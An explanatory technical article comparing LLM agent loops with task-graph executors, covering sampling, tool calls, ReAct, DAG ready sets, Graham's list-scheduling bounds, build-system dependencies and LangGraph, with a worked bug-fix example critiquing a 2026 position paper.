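# Agent loops and task-graph executors: when an LLM agent's next action is fixed by structure and when a model chooses it

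## Background: how agent loops and task graphs work

An LLM agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a large language model (LLM) and carrying out some of what it writes, such as a web search, a shell command, or a file edit. In an agent loop, the model chooses each step after reading what has happened so far. A task graph instead sets out the steps beforehand, with arrows showing which steps must finish before others can start. An ordinary program, the graph executor, then starts each step once the steps it depends on have finished. Many working systems combine the two designs.

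### Sampling, temperature and the context window

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word, about 3.5 English characters for the Claude models according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The software that serves the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next one, a different draw early on can change the rest of the reply.

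Temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and the temperature T turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose three candidate tokens score 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Halving the temperature raises the top token's probability to about 87 percent, and doubling it lowers that probability to about 51 percent. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so by convention a temperature of zero means taking the top-scoring token.

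Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. Developers also have less control over temperature than they used to. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells callers to leave temperature out of their requests, and the Kimi documentation says users cannot change the temperature of Kimi K2.6. Anyone who lets a model choose the next step should therefore treat the choice as a random draw. The text sent to the model can make some choices much more likely than others, but it rarely leaves only one possible choice.

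The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can consider at once. It includes both input and output, according to the University of Virginia computing guide. For Claude Fable 5.2 it is a million tokens. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the program resends the whole conversation with each call, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains. When the window is nearly full, an application can ask the model for a summary and replace the history with it. This is called compaction, and it may lose details. Lost details matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. If the summary leaves out a failed test, the model picks its next step as though the test had never failed, unless it runs the test again.

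### Tool calls and the harness

A model only produces text, so to act it needs a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to run a named function with given arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." In Anthropic's interface, a tool call has three fields, listed in *Handle tool calls*: an identifier, the tool's name and the input. A request to look up a river might have the identifier `call_1`, the name `search` and the input `{"query": "Danube"}`. The software uses the identifier to match the result to the request.

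The model writes the arguments, so they can be wrong. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* warns that the model may write malformed arguments or invent parameters that the function does not have, and it tells developers to check the arguments before running the function. The software can refuse the request.

Engineers call that software the harness. It calls the model, runs the tools and stores the results. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reasons at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and decides when the loop is done.

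### The agent loop in six lines

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + question
repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    history = history + reply
    if reply has no tool call: return reply
    history = history + run(reply.tool_call)
```

Anthropic's documentation describes the same loop, which continues as long as the model's reply stops to call a tool. (A reply may contain several tool calls; here it contains one.) The harness runs the stopping test on the fifth line, but the test checks only whether the model has called another tool, so in a normal run the model ends the loop by replying without a tool call. The harness also has to handle a few other endings, such as a refusal or a reply that hits its token limit.

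An agent with one tool, an encyclopedia search, might be asked "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" On the first call, the model receives only the instructions and the question, and it replies with a request to search for the Danube. The harness runs the search and appends the result, which gives a length of about 2,850 kilometres. On the second call, the model receives the history so far and requests a search for the Rhine, which returns a length of about 1,230 kilometres. On the third call, the model receives the updated history and replies in plain text, "Yes, by a wide margin." The loop ends because this reply contains no tool call. The run has taken three model calls and two searches, and the harness has sent the Danube article to the model twice.

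The six lines don't specify two searches. The model could have started with the Rhine, searched for a list of Europe's longest rivers, or answered from its training without searching. All of these are valid runs of the same program. A developer learns the sequence of steps by running the agent and reading the trace, the record of what it did.

### ReAct and the spread of the pattern

The usual reference for this pattern is a paper of October 2022 by researchers at Princeton and Google. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set it up as follows. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and takes an action a_t according to a policy π(a_t | c_t), where the context is

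c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t).

That context is the `history` variable above, and the policy is the model. The cycle of acting and observing predates ReAct. One of the paper's baselines only acts, and it loosely resembles WebGPT, a web-browsing model from 2021. ReAct added another type of action, the "thought", which is a sentence the model writes to itself. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it is added to the context and so influences the model's next choice.

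PaLM-540B, a Google model, could choose among three actions in the question-answering experiments. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page didn't exist. `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence on the page that contained the string, and `finish[answer]` ended the run. The model picked up the format from handwritten examples, six for HotpotQA (questions that need at least two Wikipedia passages) and three for FEVER (claims to verify).

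| Method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only, no Wikipedia | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |

Adding thoughts raised scores by about two points over acting alone, but on HotpotQA the loop did slightly worse than a model that didn't use Wikipedia. These scores come from a 2022 model, so they are weak evidence about agents today.

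The paper's failure analysis has aged better. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed HotpotQA runs and attributed 47 percent of them to reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept generating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23 percent failed because a search returned nothing useful. The six lines contain no guard against repetition, so if the history leads the model to a useless search once, a slightly longer history may well lead it there again. To limit this, the paper capped runs at seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER. In one variant, when a run reached the cap without an answer, the system took a majority vote among several answers that the model reasoned out without Wikipedia, and the HotpotQA score rose to 35.1. The cap is a fixed rule that any harness can apply by counting steps, so the model no longer decides whether to continue past that point.

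The loop has since become the common design. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Hu, 2026), a position paper that argues for replacing the loop, reports finding it in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects. Commercial coding agents use it too. OpenAI's account of how Codex works begins with the loop, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the Codex harness as a loop with added components for managing the context. A single request to fix a bug can lead such an agent to read several files, run the tests, edit the code, run the tests again, fix a formatting error, and run the tests once more.

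### Task graphs and the programs that run them

A task graph writes the order down first. The river question fits into four steps, or nodes:

- A: take the two river names from the question
- B: look up the first river
- C: look up the second river
- D: compare the lengths

The arrows, or edges, run from A to B, A to C, B to D and C to D. The node at an arrow's tail is a predecessor of the node at its head, so A is the predecessor of both B and C, and D has two predecessors, B and C. No path along the arrows leads back to its starting node, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

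A topological order of a graph is a list of its nodes in which each node comes after all its predecessors. Here A, B, C, D is a topological order, and so is A, C, B, D, but A, B, D, C is not, because D comes before its predecessor C. A complete topological order exists if and only if the graph has no directed cycles, according to the documentation of *graphlib*, a standard Python module for computing these orders.

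If a graph has a cycle, its nodes can't be listed so that each comes after its predecessors, because every node on the cycle would have to come before itself. Any finite acyclic graph can be listed this way. A walk backwards along the arrows from any node never returns to a node it has already visited, so it must end at a node with no predecessors. That node goes first in the list and is deleted from the graph, and the same steps are repeated on what remains.

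The argument is also a recipe for running the graph. Python's module supports it directly, and Real Python describes the procedure: a program asks for the nodes that are ready, runs them, reports them done and asks again. For the rivers it gets A, then B and C together, then D. (The nodes that may start at a given moment form the ready set.)

Because a DAG has no cycles, it cannot contain a loop such as "run the tests, repair the code, and repeat until they pass." Whoever draws the graph must either put the whole loop inside a single node or write out a fixed number of rounds.

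Companies ran graphs of this type long before anyone put a language model in one. Apache Airflow, for example, is an open-source workflow engine that a firm might use to rebuild its sales tables every night. Its users describe the tasks and their dependencies in a Python file. Airflow's term for the result is "Dag" rather than "DAG", because the word now means more there than it does in mathematics. Apache Airflow's *Scheduler* describes the component that monitors all the tasks, triggers each one once its dependencies are complete, and uses a separate executor to run the tasks that are ready.

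By default, a task waits until all its direct predecessors have succeeded. Apache Airflow's *Dags* lists other rules users can choose, such as starting a task as soon as one predecessor has succeeded, or once all have finished, whatever the outcome. A Dag can also include a branching task, which uses earlier results to select the task that follows, and Airflow skips the other paths. The branching task can select only tasks that are already in the file and directly downstream of it.

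The Dag controls only how tasks run, such as their order, retries and time limits, and not what happens inside them. A node can hold a database query or a call to an LLM. If a model carries out step D in the river graph, sampling may change the wording of the comparison or even introduce errors into it, but it cannot make D run before C has finished.

### Who directs the work

Airflow's users would call the river graph a workflow, and many people would call it an agent as soon as a model did one of the steps. The programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone shares their definition. He was writing in a blog post that recommended Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, and had the same title. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines a workflow as a system in which LLMs and tools follow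 "predefined code paths", and an agent as one in which LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability, and agents for tasks where nobody can foresee the number of steps. They draw on work with dozens of teams but give no measurements comparing workflows with agents.

The definition depends on who directs the work, regardless of whether steps run at the same time. The two are easy to confuse because graphs make parallel steps so visible. Anthropic's workflow patterns include parallelization, in which code splits a task into independent parts and runs them side by side, or gives the same task to several model calls and combines the answers. Prompt chaining is also a workflow, but its calls run in sequence because each works on the output of the previous one. In the river trace, the model directed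 everything, and the searches also ran one at a time.

Whether a system loops doesn't determine whether it is a workflow or an agent. In one of Anthropic's workflow patterns, one model call writes a draft and a second criticises it, and code passes the text between them for repeated rounds. Hugging Face's blog post *Workflow vs. Agent* makes the same point about loops and bases the distinction on who controls the next action at runtime.

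Even so, some systems don't fit neatly under either label. In the pattern that Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers, a central model breaks the task into subtasks, hands them to other model calls and combines the results. Anthropic classifies this as a workflow, although the code fixes only the sequence of splitting, delegating and combining, and the model decides what the subtasks are. The labels seem to fit single decisions better than whole systems, so for a mixed design it is more useful to ask whether code or a model made each decision. Hu's position paper likewise uses two separate scales, one for how many steps may start at a given moment and one for how far an outsider can inspect the rule that picks among them, and places the agent loop at the bottom of both.

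## The ready set and the rule that picks from it

Hu's position paper, published in April 2026, treats the agent loop and the graph executor as two kinds of scheduler, the part of a system that decides which piece of work starts next. It offers definitions, proofs and an experimental plan, but no implementation or results, so its claims about speed and reliability are predictions. Readers can check the definitions by hand, and some need correcting.

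### The five parts of an execution system

Hu describes an execution system by five things:

- the states S, which record whether each node is pending, ready, running, executed, failed and so on
- the ready set U(S), the nodes that may start when the system is in state S
- the scheduling policy P, which picks a node from the ready set
- the outcomes O, which are success, failure, retry and escalate (pass the problem to a higher level of recovery)
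- the transition function Δ, which takes the current state, a node and its outcome, and returns the next state

The executor computes the ready set, lets the policy pick, runs the chosen node, updates the states and starts again. With V for the nodes, E for the edges and s_v for the state of node v, the ready set is

U(S) = { v ∈ V : s_v = ready, and s_u = executed for every edge (u, v) ∈ E }

Airflow applies this rule by default, and it is much older than language models. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, called a task "ready" when all its predecessors were complete. Chen (2025) gives MIT students the same definition in *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*.

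The formula fails for a node that needs only one of its predecessors. Hu's design allows such nodes and gives them a separate rule.

Hu defines the policy as a function that returns one node, but the design starts every ready node at once. The simpler fix is to let the policy return any subset of the ready set. The policy could instead keep returning one node and be called again right after each start, without waiting for the node to finish. However, Δ changes the state only when a node produces an outcome, so nothing in the five parts records that a node has started, and the policy might pick the same one again.

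Hu calls a system a single-ready-unit scheduler if its ready set holds at most one node in every reachable state. If any reachable state has two or more ready nodes, the system is a multi-ready-unit scheduler. These labels depend on the plan as well as the executor. Airflow is a single-ready-unit scheduler when it runs a straight chain of tasks, and Hu concedes that the same is true of the proposed design. The labels are based on the number of nodes that may start, which can differ from the number running. An executor with a single worker is still a multi-ready-unit scheduler on the river graph, even though it never looks up both rivers at once.

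Hu then arranges systems along three axes: the size of the ready set, how explicit the policy is, and whether the policy is deterministic, so that the same state always leads to the same pick. Explicitness ranges from a model's unstated inference over its context, through prompts that constrain the model's output, to written rules over recorded states. The agent loop sits at the low end of all three axes and Airflow at the high end. Hu presents this as a classification, not a theorem.

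A deterministic policy can start steps in a different order from one run to the next, because the state includes which nodes have finished, and model calls and searches take varying amounts of time. If the Danube lookup finishes before the Rhine lookup in one run but after it in another, the executor passes through different states and may start later steps in a different order.

A system can compute its ready set entirely from structure while the rule that picks from it remains implicit in a model. In the scheduler that *MoSAIC* (2026) describes, a program computes the queue of ready tasks from a graph, and a language model selects the next one. A sample prompt lists two ready tasks with their rank, depth and number of successors. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) describes a harness that switches between graph execution and model control during a run. Each tool result changes which stored graph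 nodes are eligible, and a selector either starts one of them or hands control back to the model, which can write another graph.

### A bug fix, run both ways

Hu's worked example is the ten-step task of fixing an authentication bug in a Python program and updating the documentation. The steps and dependencies below are Hu's, but the durations are illustrative because Hu gives none.

| Step | Waits for | Seconds |
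|---|---|---|
| search_auth | nothing | 2 |
| search_utils | nothing | 2 |
| read_auth | search_auth | 1 |
| read_utils | search_utils | 1 |
| analyze | read_auth and read_utils | 20 |
| fix_A | analyze | 30 |
| fix_B | analyze | 30 |
| run_tests | fix_A or fix_B | 60 |
| update_docs | analyze | 25 |
| report | run_tests and update_docs | 10 |

In the agent loop, the model uses its first five turns to search for the authentication files, search for the helper files, read one file, read the other and work out the cause. It writes patch A on turn 6 and runs the tests on turn 7, where two fail. It writes patch B on turn 8, and the tests pass on turn 9. Hu counts 11 turns in total, which leaves two for the documentation and the report.

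The graph executor gets through the task in six rounds:

1. search_auth, search_utils
2. read_auth, read_utils
3. analyze
4. fix_A, fix_B, update_docs
5. run_tests
6. report

Hu writes in the summary that four of the six rounds start several nodes, but the trace shows three such rounds, and Hu also gives three in the commentary on the trace.

A bigger flaw in comparing 11 turns with six rounds is that different things fail in the two runs. In the loop, the model writes patch A and the tests reject it. In the graph run, the step that writes patch A fails, so only patch B reaches the tests, and it passes the first time. The graph run could have gone worse if it had produced the same patch A as the loop. The test step becomes ready as soon as one patch exists, and if patch A were finished first, the executor would skip patch B and the tests would then fail. Skipped is a final state in Hu's design,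 so patch B couldn't be written without a new plan version, whereas the loop just writes it on the next turn.

Round 4 is also doubtful because fix_A and fix_B patch the same bug, and if they edit the same files at the same time, one may overwrite the other unless each has its own copy of the code. Neither step needs the other's result, so no edge joins them and both enter the ready set despite this risk. Hu has a rule against speculatively starting steps in parallel when they have serious side effects, including writes. Applied strictly, it would forbid starting fix_A and fix_B together in Hu's own example.

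### What counts as ready in an agent loop

Hu argues that an agent loop has a ready set of one because the model produces exactly one action per step. The formula for the ready set doesn't apply directly, since a loop has no nodes or edges before it runs. In effect, Hu treats each tool call the model requests as a new node, and that node is the only one the harness finds to run.

This creates a problem for the rest of the classification. Hu acknowledges that with at most one node to pick, the policy has no decision to make. That makes the policy deterministic. Yet Hu calls the loop's policy non-deterministic because the same context can lead to different actions. The actions differ because of what the model writes in the tool call, and by this way of counting, the model writes it before there is a ready set to pick from.

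The ready set can instead include every tool call the harness would accept, with the model as the policy that picks from it. This is closer to how Yao and colleagues define ReAct, where the policy picks from a set of possible actions. Since ReAct's search and finish actions accept any string, the ready set at each step is practically unlimited.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes an older version of the same division in production systems, which are programs made of rules, each with a precondition and an action. Its example is a thermostat by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. One rule turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Another calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater if the temperature is below 32 degrees. At 20 degrees with the furnace off, both preconditions hold, so the system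 needs a way to choose between the rules. A Markov algorithm, which is a production system with a priority order, takes the highest-priority rule that applies. Soar, an architecture for modelling thought, uses further rules to rank the candidate actions and takes the best. Sumers and colleagues suggest viewing a language model as a probability distribution over which rule to apply. On that view, an agent loop has a very large ready set and picks from it using a random policy that nobody can read.

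Counting only the requested call as ready explains why the loop is slow. The harness holds one call at a time, so nothing overlaps and the run takes as long as all its steps combined. Counting every permitted call as ready explains why nobody can predict the trace, and why removing a tool makes an agent more predictable even though it already ran one call at a time.

The number of permitted calls isn't comparable to the size of a graph's ready set, because permitted calls may depend on each other. For example, a harness may permit both reading a file and editing it when the edit should follow the read. In a correct graph, two ready nodes don't need each other's results, because all their dependencies have already finished.

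Hu seems to use both ways of counting. The loop scores low on ready-set size because Hu counts the requested call, and low on explicitness and determinism because the model chooses among the permitted calls. When a model requests several calls in one reply, Hu counts a ready set larger than one and attributes its contents to the model. A ready set of one is therefore specific to loops that request one call at a time, and many loops don't have that restriction.

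### Fallback and branching without parallel starts

Hu also claims that a single-ready-unit scheduler cannot represent concurrent, conditional or fallback execution. This follows from the definition for concurrent execution, at least if the single unit is one tool call, but not for conditional or fallback execution. Hu's own loop trace contains a fallback, in which the model tries patch B after patch A fails the tests.

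Behavior trees show that a loop's fallback can be specified by its structure. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) describes them as a way to structure how a robot or game character switches between tasks. A Sequence node runs its children in order and stops at the first failure. A Fallback node tries its children in order and stops at the first success. A Condition node checks whether something is true and reports success or failure, which is enough for branching. Only a Parallel node runs its children side by side, so a tree without one has at most one action running at a time.

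The repair part of the bug fix could look like this:

```
Fallback
    Sequence: apply patch A, run the tests
    Sequence: undo patch A, apply patch B, run the tests
```

If patch A fails its tests, the upper Sequence fails and the Fallback node moves to the lower one. A standard behavior tree keeps rechecking earlier children, so a designer would use the variant with memory, which records which children have already succeeded or failed. Anyone can read the order of attempts before the run, and at most one step is ever ready. The tree can also handle a patch that is written but fails its tests, which Hu's graph can do only with a new plan version.

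Hu's claim is partly right, because nobody can read the order of attempts from an agent loop's code. But this concerns how explicit the policy is, which is separate from the size of the ready set. Hu's own classification supports this distinction, because state machines, which branch on conditions, have at most one ready unit in it, and Hu still rates them more expressive than agent loops.

### The longest chain limits the speedup

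Starting steps in parallel saves time, and the graph sets an upper limit on how much. The ten steps in the bug fix add up to 181 seconds, the time one worker would need. Chen calls this the work, T_1. The longest chain of dependent steps is search, read, analyze, fix, test and report, which takes 2 + 1 + 20 + 30 + 60 + 10 = 123 seconds. This is the span, T_∞, the time needed with unlimited workers.

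Two limits hold for the finishing time T_P with P workers:

T_P ≥ T_1 / P

T_P ≥ T_∞

The upper line holds because P workers can do at most P seconds of work per second, and the lower line holds because steps on a chain can't overlap. The speedup over one worker can therefore never exceed T_1 / T_∞ = 181 / 123, or about 1.5. The 58 seconds saved are the time taken by the second search, the second read, the second patch and the documentation, which all run alongside longer steps.

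Hu writes that wall-clock time falls in proportion to the available parallelism, so going from 11 turns to six rounds suggests a 1.8-fold speedup. That estimate treats all rounds as equally long, but here reading the files takes one second and testing takes 60.

Even 1.5 overstates the graph's advantage, because the 181 seconds include writing both patches, and an agent loop writes the second only if the first fails. If patch A passes, the loop takes 151 seconds, and the graph, at 123 seconds, is only 1.2 times as fast. If patch A fails, the loop takes 241 seconds, including a second run of the tests. The graph would also have to test twice, under a new plan version, and would take at least 183 seconds even if patch B were already written, for a speedup of at most 1.3.

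These sums leave out the time the model spends deciding. In a loop, the model spends a little time deciding on every turn. When a model draws up a graph, one planning call has to finish before anything else can start, so its full length is added to the longest chain. When patch A passes, the graph saves 28 seconds, so it is slower than the loop if planning takes over 28 seconds longer than all the loop's decisions together.

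To finish sooner, a designer has to shorten the longest chain. Splitting the tests into two 30-second halves that run in parallel would cut it to 93 seconds. Speeding up the documentation step would not save any time. Hu points out that the report waits for the tests, even though a person would start drafting it after the analysis. If half the report could be written early, the run would finish five seconds sooner.

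The executor should also recompute the ready set whenever a node finishes, not only at the end of a round. This makes no difference with the durations above, but if the documentation took 50 seconds, an executor that waited for all of round 4 to finish would needlessly delay the tests by 20 seconds.

### Picking when workers are scarce

The picking rule matters only when ready steps outnumber workers. Otherwise, the executor can start every ready step immediately, and the run then takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps.

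For this case, Graham studied a rule now known as list scheduling. It starts with a list of all the tasks in a fixed order of priority. Whenever a processor is free, it scans the list from the top and takes the first task that is ready and not yet started. It stays idle only if there is no such task.

Graham's model has no either-or joins, so suppose that the tests need both patches. The total work is still 181 seconds and the longest chain is still 123. With two workers, the analysis ends at 23 seconds and three steps become ready. If both patches come first in the list, they finish at 53 seconds, the documentation runs alongside the tests, and everything is done at 123 seconds. If patch A and the documentation come first, patch B can't start until 48 seconds. The tests then run from 78 to 138 seconds and the report is finished at 148, which is 25 seconds later solely because of the order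 of the list.

Graham proved a limit on how bad the order can be. A worker is idle only when no unstarted task is ready. At such moments some other worker must be running a task that the rest are waiting for, and Graham showed that these tasks can be picked so that they all lie on one chain. Idle moments therefore add up to at most T_∞. At most n − 1 of the n workers can be idle at once, so the total idle time is at most (n − 1)·T_∞. Working time and idle time together make up n times the finishing time T_n, which gives

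T_n ≤ (T_1 + (n − 1)·T_∞) / n

For two workers the limit is (181 + 123) / 2 = 152 seconds, and the bad list took 148. Because no schedule can finish before T_1 / n or before T_∞, the limit also implies that list scheduling never takes more than 2 − 1/n times as long as the best possible schedule, or 1.5 times for two workers. Chen teaches a looser limit, T_1 / P + T_∞, which is easier to remember but here gives 213.5 seconds, longer than one worker would need alone.

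Hu cites this result and says it gives guarantees when model calls take roughly constant time. But Graham's proof allows tasks of any duration, and the rule doesn't use those durations. The proof does assume identical workers, tasks that run without interruption, and task durations that don't depend on what else is running. The last assumption may be false for model calls that share one provider's capacity.

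Adding workers while keeping the same list can even slow a run down. One of Graham's constructions, applied to two and three workers, has three very short tasks, three medium tasks of length 1 and one long task of length 3. The medium tasks can't start until the last short task finishes, and they come before the long task on the list. With two workers, one comes free while the other is still running the last short task. No medium task is ready, so the free worker takes the long task while the other goes on to do the medium tasks, and the run takes about 3 units. With three workers, all the short tasks finish together, the medium tasks occupy every worker, and the long task starts last, so the run takes about 4 units.

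A natural improvement is to start the ready task that heads the longest remaining chain. In the bug fix, each patch heads a chain of 100 seconds and the documentation heads one of 35, so this rule starts both patches first and the run finishes at 123 seconds. Graham's guarantee for this rule is only a little better, at 2 − 2/(n + 1) times the length of the best schedule, or about 1.33 times with two workers. The rule also needs durations in advance, which are guesses for model calls.

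Recent measurements suggest that the choice of rule matters for agents too. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026) tested scheduling for groups of agents whose providers cap their use. It compared HEFT, a classical rule that ranks tasks by the longest chain still ahead of them, with a planner that repeatedly recomputed its schedule to account for the caps. The planner finished first on 78 of 80 task graphs, and was 142 seconds faster on average. Both methods also choose which model runs each step, so the order of steps can't account for the whole difference. Still, starting everything that is ready looks like a poor default when chains are long and caps are tight.

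### Ready steps that should wait

A step can be ready and still not be worth running. *LazyAgent* (2026) describes conventional schedulers as running every step once it is ready, and proposes running a ready step only if the current request needs it. If a user asks only what caused the authentication bug, the patch and documentation steps become ready after the analysis, but the request doesn't need them. When the user does want a fix, it is less clear whether to run patch B right away. Waiting until patch A has failed its tests saves 30 seconds of work if patch A passes, but delays the finish by 30 seconds if it fails.

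A needed step may also benefit from information that hasn't arrived yet. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Agent Compiler*, call this a soft dependency. Their example is a travel agent with a route and dates that is waiting for a hotel query, which may reveal booking restrictions. The agent can act on what it has, wait for the query, or speculate by preparing a reversible itinerary and committing to it only when the query returns.

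The documentation step in the bug fix has the same three options. It could start as soon as it is ready, at 23 seconds, but the patch it describes may later fail the tests. Waiting for the tests to pass would move the finish from 123 to 148 seconds. Drafting the text early and publishing it after the tests would avoid most of that delay. Hu's policy doesn't allow waiting, because it must return a node whenever one is ready, but a policy that returns a subset can wait by returning the empty set.

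Yan and colleagues trained a small network to make this choice. For each option a, it predicts the quality q_a of the final result and up to four costs c_aj, such as delay and rework. It then computes

U_a = α·q_a − Σ_j λ_j·c_aj

The weights α and λ_j represent how much the operator cares about quality and each cost. The scheduler makes a fixed adjustment to the scores, which can favour waiting, and then takes the permitted option with the highest score. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, an agent with this scheduler completed 276 of 417 tasks, while ReAct with the same model completed 191. The gap is large given that the scheduler makes only one such decision per task. But each method kept its own budget and access to information, so better timing may explain only part of the gain.

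## Dependencies known in advance and dependencies discovered during the run

The bug-fix graph contains one reading step for each search, and whoever draws it has to choose that number before either search runs. If the authentication search finds four relevant files, the graph has three too few reading steps.

Not knowing which file to read is a smaller problem, because the step read_auth can take the file's name from the search results, just as a patch takes its content from the analysis. Neither needs a new node or arrow. A dependency is static if both steps and the arrow between them exist before the run starts, even though the data the arrow will carry doesn't exist yet. It is dynamic if one step's result determines whether another step exists or which steps that other step must wait for.

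### What a build system can list before it starts

Long before language models, programmers encountered dynamic dependencies in build systems, the tools that turn source files into finished software. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2018) compares several of these tools and counts Excel as one, since it also recomputes results in an order that respects their dependencies.

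Make reads a file that names every output and its inputs, so it can work out the whole graph and a topological order before it compiles anything. Shake can also build an archive of the files listed in `release.txt` when the build itself generates `release.txt`. In that case, the archive's dependencies can't be known until `release.txt` exists.

Mokhov and colleagues make the distinction precise by treating each task as a recipe that must request its inputs by name. They can list a task's dependencies without doing the work by running the recipe with a dummy function that records each name and returns no value. This gives the complete list for `A1 + A2`, because the recipe requests both cells whatever they contain. It fails for `INDIRECT("A" & C1)`, which uses the value of C1 to build the name of another cell, so the recipe can't make its next request without the real value of C1. Functional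 programmers call a task applicative if its requests never depend on values returned earlier, and monadic if they may.

A formula such as `IF(C1=1, B2, A2)` is monadic by this definition, but the formula's text shows both candidates, B2 and A2. Excel uses this when a cell changes, marking every formula that mentions the cell for recalculation, even those that mention it only in a branch they won't use. Mokhov later wrote a Haskell library for such in-between computations, which lets a program list all their possible effects in advance.

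| Formula | Known before the run | Open until the run |
|---|---|---|
| `A1 + A2` | Both inputs | Only their values |
| `IF(C1=1, B2, A2)` | C1 and the two candidates | Which candidate it needs |
| `INDIRECT("A" & C1)` | C1 | Which other cell it needs |

The same differences matter for agents. Suppose the analysis in the bug fix can lead to either a 30-second patch or a 5-second configuration change, followed by the same tests and report. The longest chain takes 123 seconds with the patch or 98 with the configuration change, so an operator knows the worst case before the run and can check both repairs for anything dangerous. If the analysis can call for any repair at all, the graph doesn't give a maximum time.

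A list of possible dependencies can also contain a cycle that never occurs in a run. Mokhov and colleagues give the example of a spreadsheet in which B1 needs B2 only when C1 is 1, and B2 needs B1 only when C1 is something else. Each run uses at most one of these dependencies, so the spreadsheet always works, but a checker that rejected every cycle among possible dependencies would reject it.

Dependencies discovered during the run also change how the executor has to work. When Excel reaches a cell it hasn't computed yet, it abandons the current formula, computes the missing cell and starts the formula again. Shake pauses the task and resumes it once the missing file is ready. Restarting a formula takes little compute, but restarting a model call means paying for it twice, and the second call may produce a different request. An agent loop works more like Shake, stopping at a tool call and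 continuing from the same history when the result arrives.

Mitchell (2014) argued in *applicative vs monadic build systems* that monadic systems are more powerful than applicative ones. The programmer jyn adds, in *what is a build system, anyway?*, that very few build systems are purely applicative and that almost all have an escape hatch. Agents will probably need one too, given how often compiling software does.

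### Templates, realized graphs and traces

When the steps become known does not determine whether a model chooses them. In Shake, steps become known during the run, but ordinary code chooses them by reading a list and requiring each file on it. In LLMCompiler, a planning model writes a complete graph for each request before the first step runs.

In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of 77 works, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between templates, realized graphs and traces. A template is the reusable design that exists before a request arrives. A realized graph is the structure that one run uses, and a trace records that run's events, including observations and costs. For the river question, the graph executor's template has four nodes, and its realized graph is the same. The agent loop's template is a cycle between a model call and a tool call, and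 its realized graph was two searches and an answer.

Yue and colleagues point out that every run has a realized graph. Anyone can therefore draw a graph of a finished agent-loop run, but the drawing is not evidence that a graph governed the run. Similarly, for build systems, Mokhov and colleagues define a function that records which inputs a monadic task fetched, but it has to run the task to get the list.

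The survey sorts methods by when they fix the graph's structure: offline, just before execution, or during it. It calls a method dynamic if it constructs, selects or edits any part of the graph for the run at hand. Hu calls a DAG "static" because it doesn't change once it is running, but it is dynamic by the survey's definition because a planner writes a new one for each task.

Branches are hard to classify as static or dynamic. Yue and colleagues call a pre-written rule such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" static, although which steps run depends on a result. They call a method dynamic if it activates parts of a fixed graph for each request. A pre-written branch that a model picks at runtime seems to fit both descriptions.

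### Rounds and conditional edges in LangGraph

LangGraph, LangChain's open-source framework, has many branches of this kind. Campos (2025) explains in *Building LangGraph* that its designers ruled out DAG frameworks such as Airflow because agents benefit from looping. They built on the algorithm behind Pregel, Google's system for large graph computations, because it allows cycles.

A LangGraph run proceeds in rounds called super-steps. Nodes read and write named slots of shared data. In each round, the executor selects the nodes whose input slots have changed, runs them in parallel on separate copies of the data, waits for all of them to finish, and merges their updates in a fixed order. The run ends when no node has new input.

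Because of the wait, the next round is the same whichever river lookup finishes first, provided both return the same results. But the slowest node delays all the others, so a slow documentation step in the bug fix would delay the tests.

An ordinary edge always leads to the same node. A conditional edge calls a routing function, which reads the shared data and returns the name of one or more nodes to run next. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, routing functions are ordinary functions and may call an LLM. When the length of a list becomes known only during the run, another feature, Send, starts one copy of a node for each item. For the four authentication files, the developer would define the reading step beforehand, and Send would run it once for each file the search found.

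Hu describes LangGraph as more flexible, with programs adding nodes and edges while the graph runs. But according to LangChain's current documentation, developers must compile a graph before running it, and they can change its nodes and edges while a run is paused. The run then resumes from its saved data under the new graph. This is closer to Hu's own plan versions than to a graph that changes itself as it runs.

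### Structure and inference in four mixed designs

A decision is structural if the harness enforces it whatever the model writes, and inferred by the model if a different reply would have changed it.

| Design | Structural | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional edge whose branch a model picks | The possible next nodes and what follows each | Which of them runs |
| Fixed graph with an agent loop inside one node | When the loop may start and which steps wait for it | Every action inside the loop and, normally, when it ends |
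| Agent loop told to follow a written checklist | Nothing about the order | The order, and whether to follow the list at all |
| Patch-and-test cycle with at most three rounds | The order within a round, the maximum, and the rule that passing tests end it | The content of each patch |

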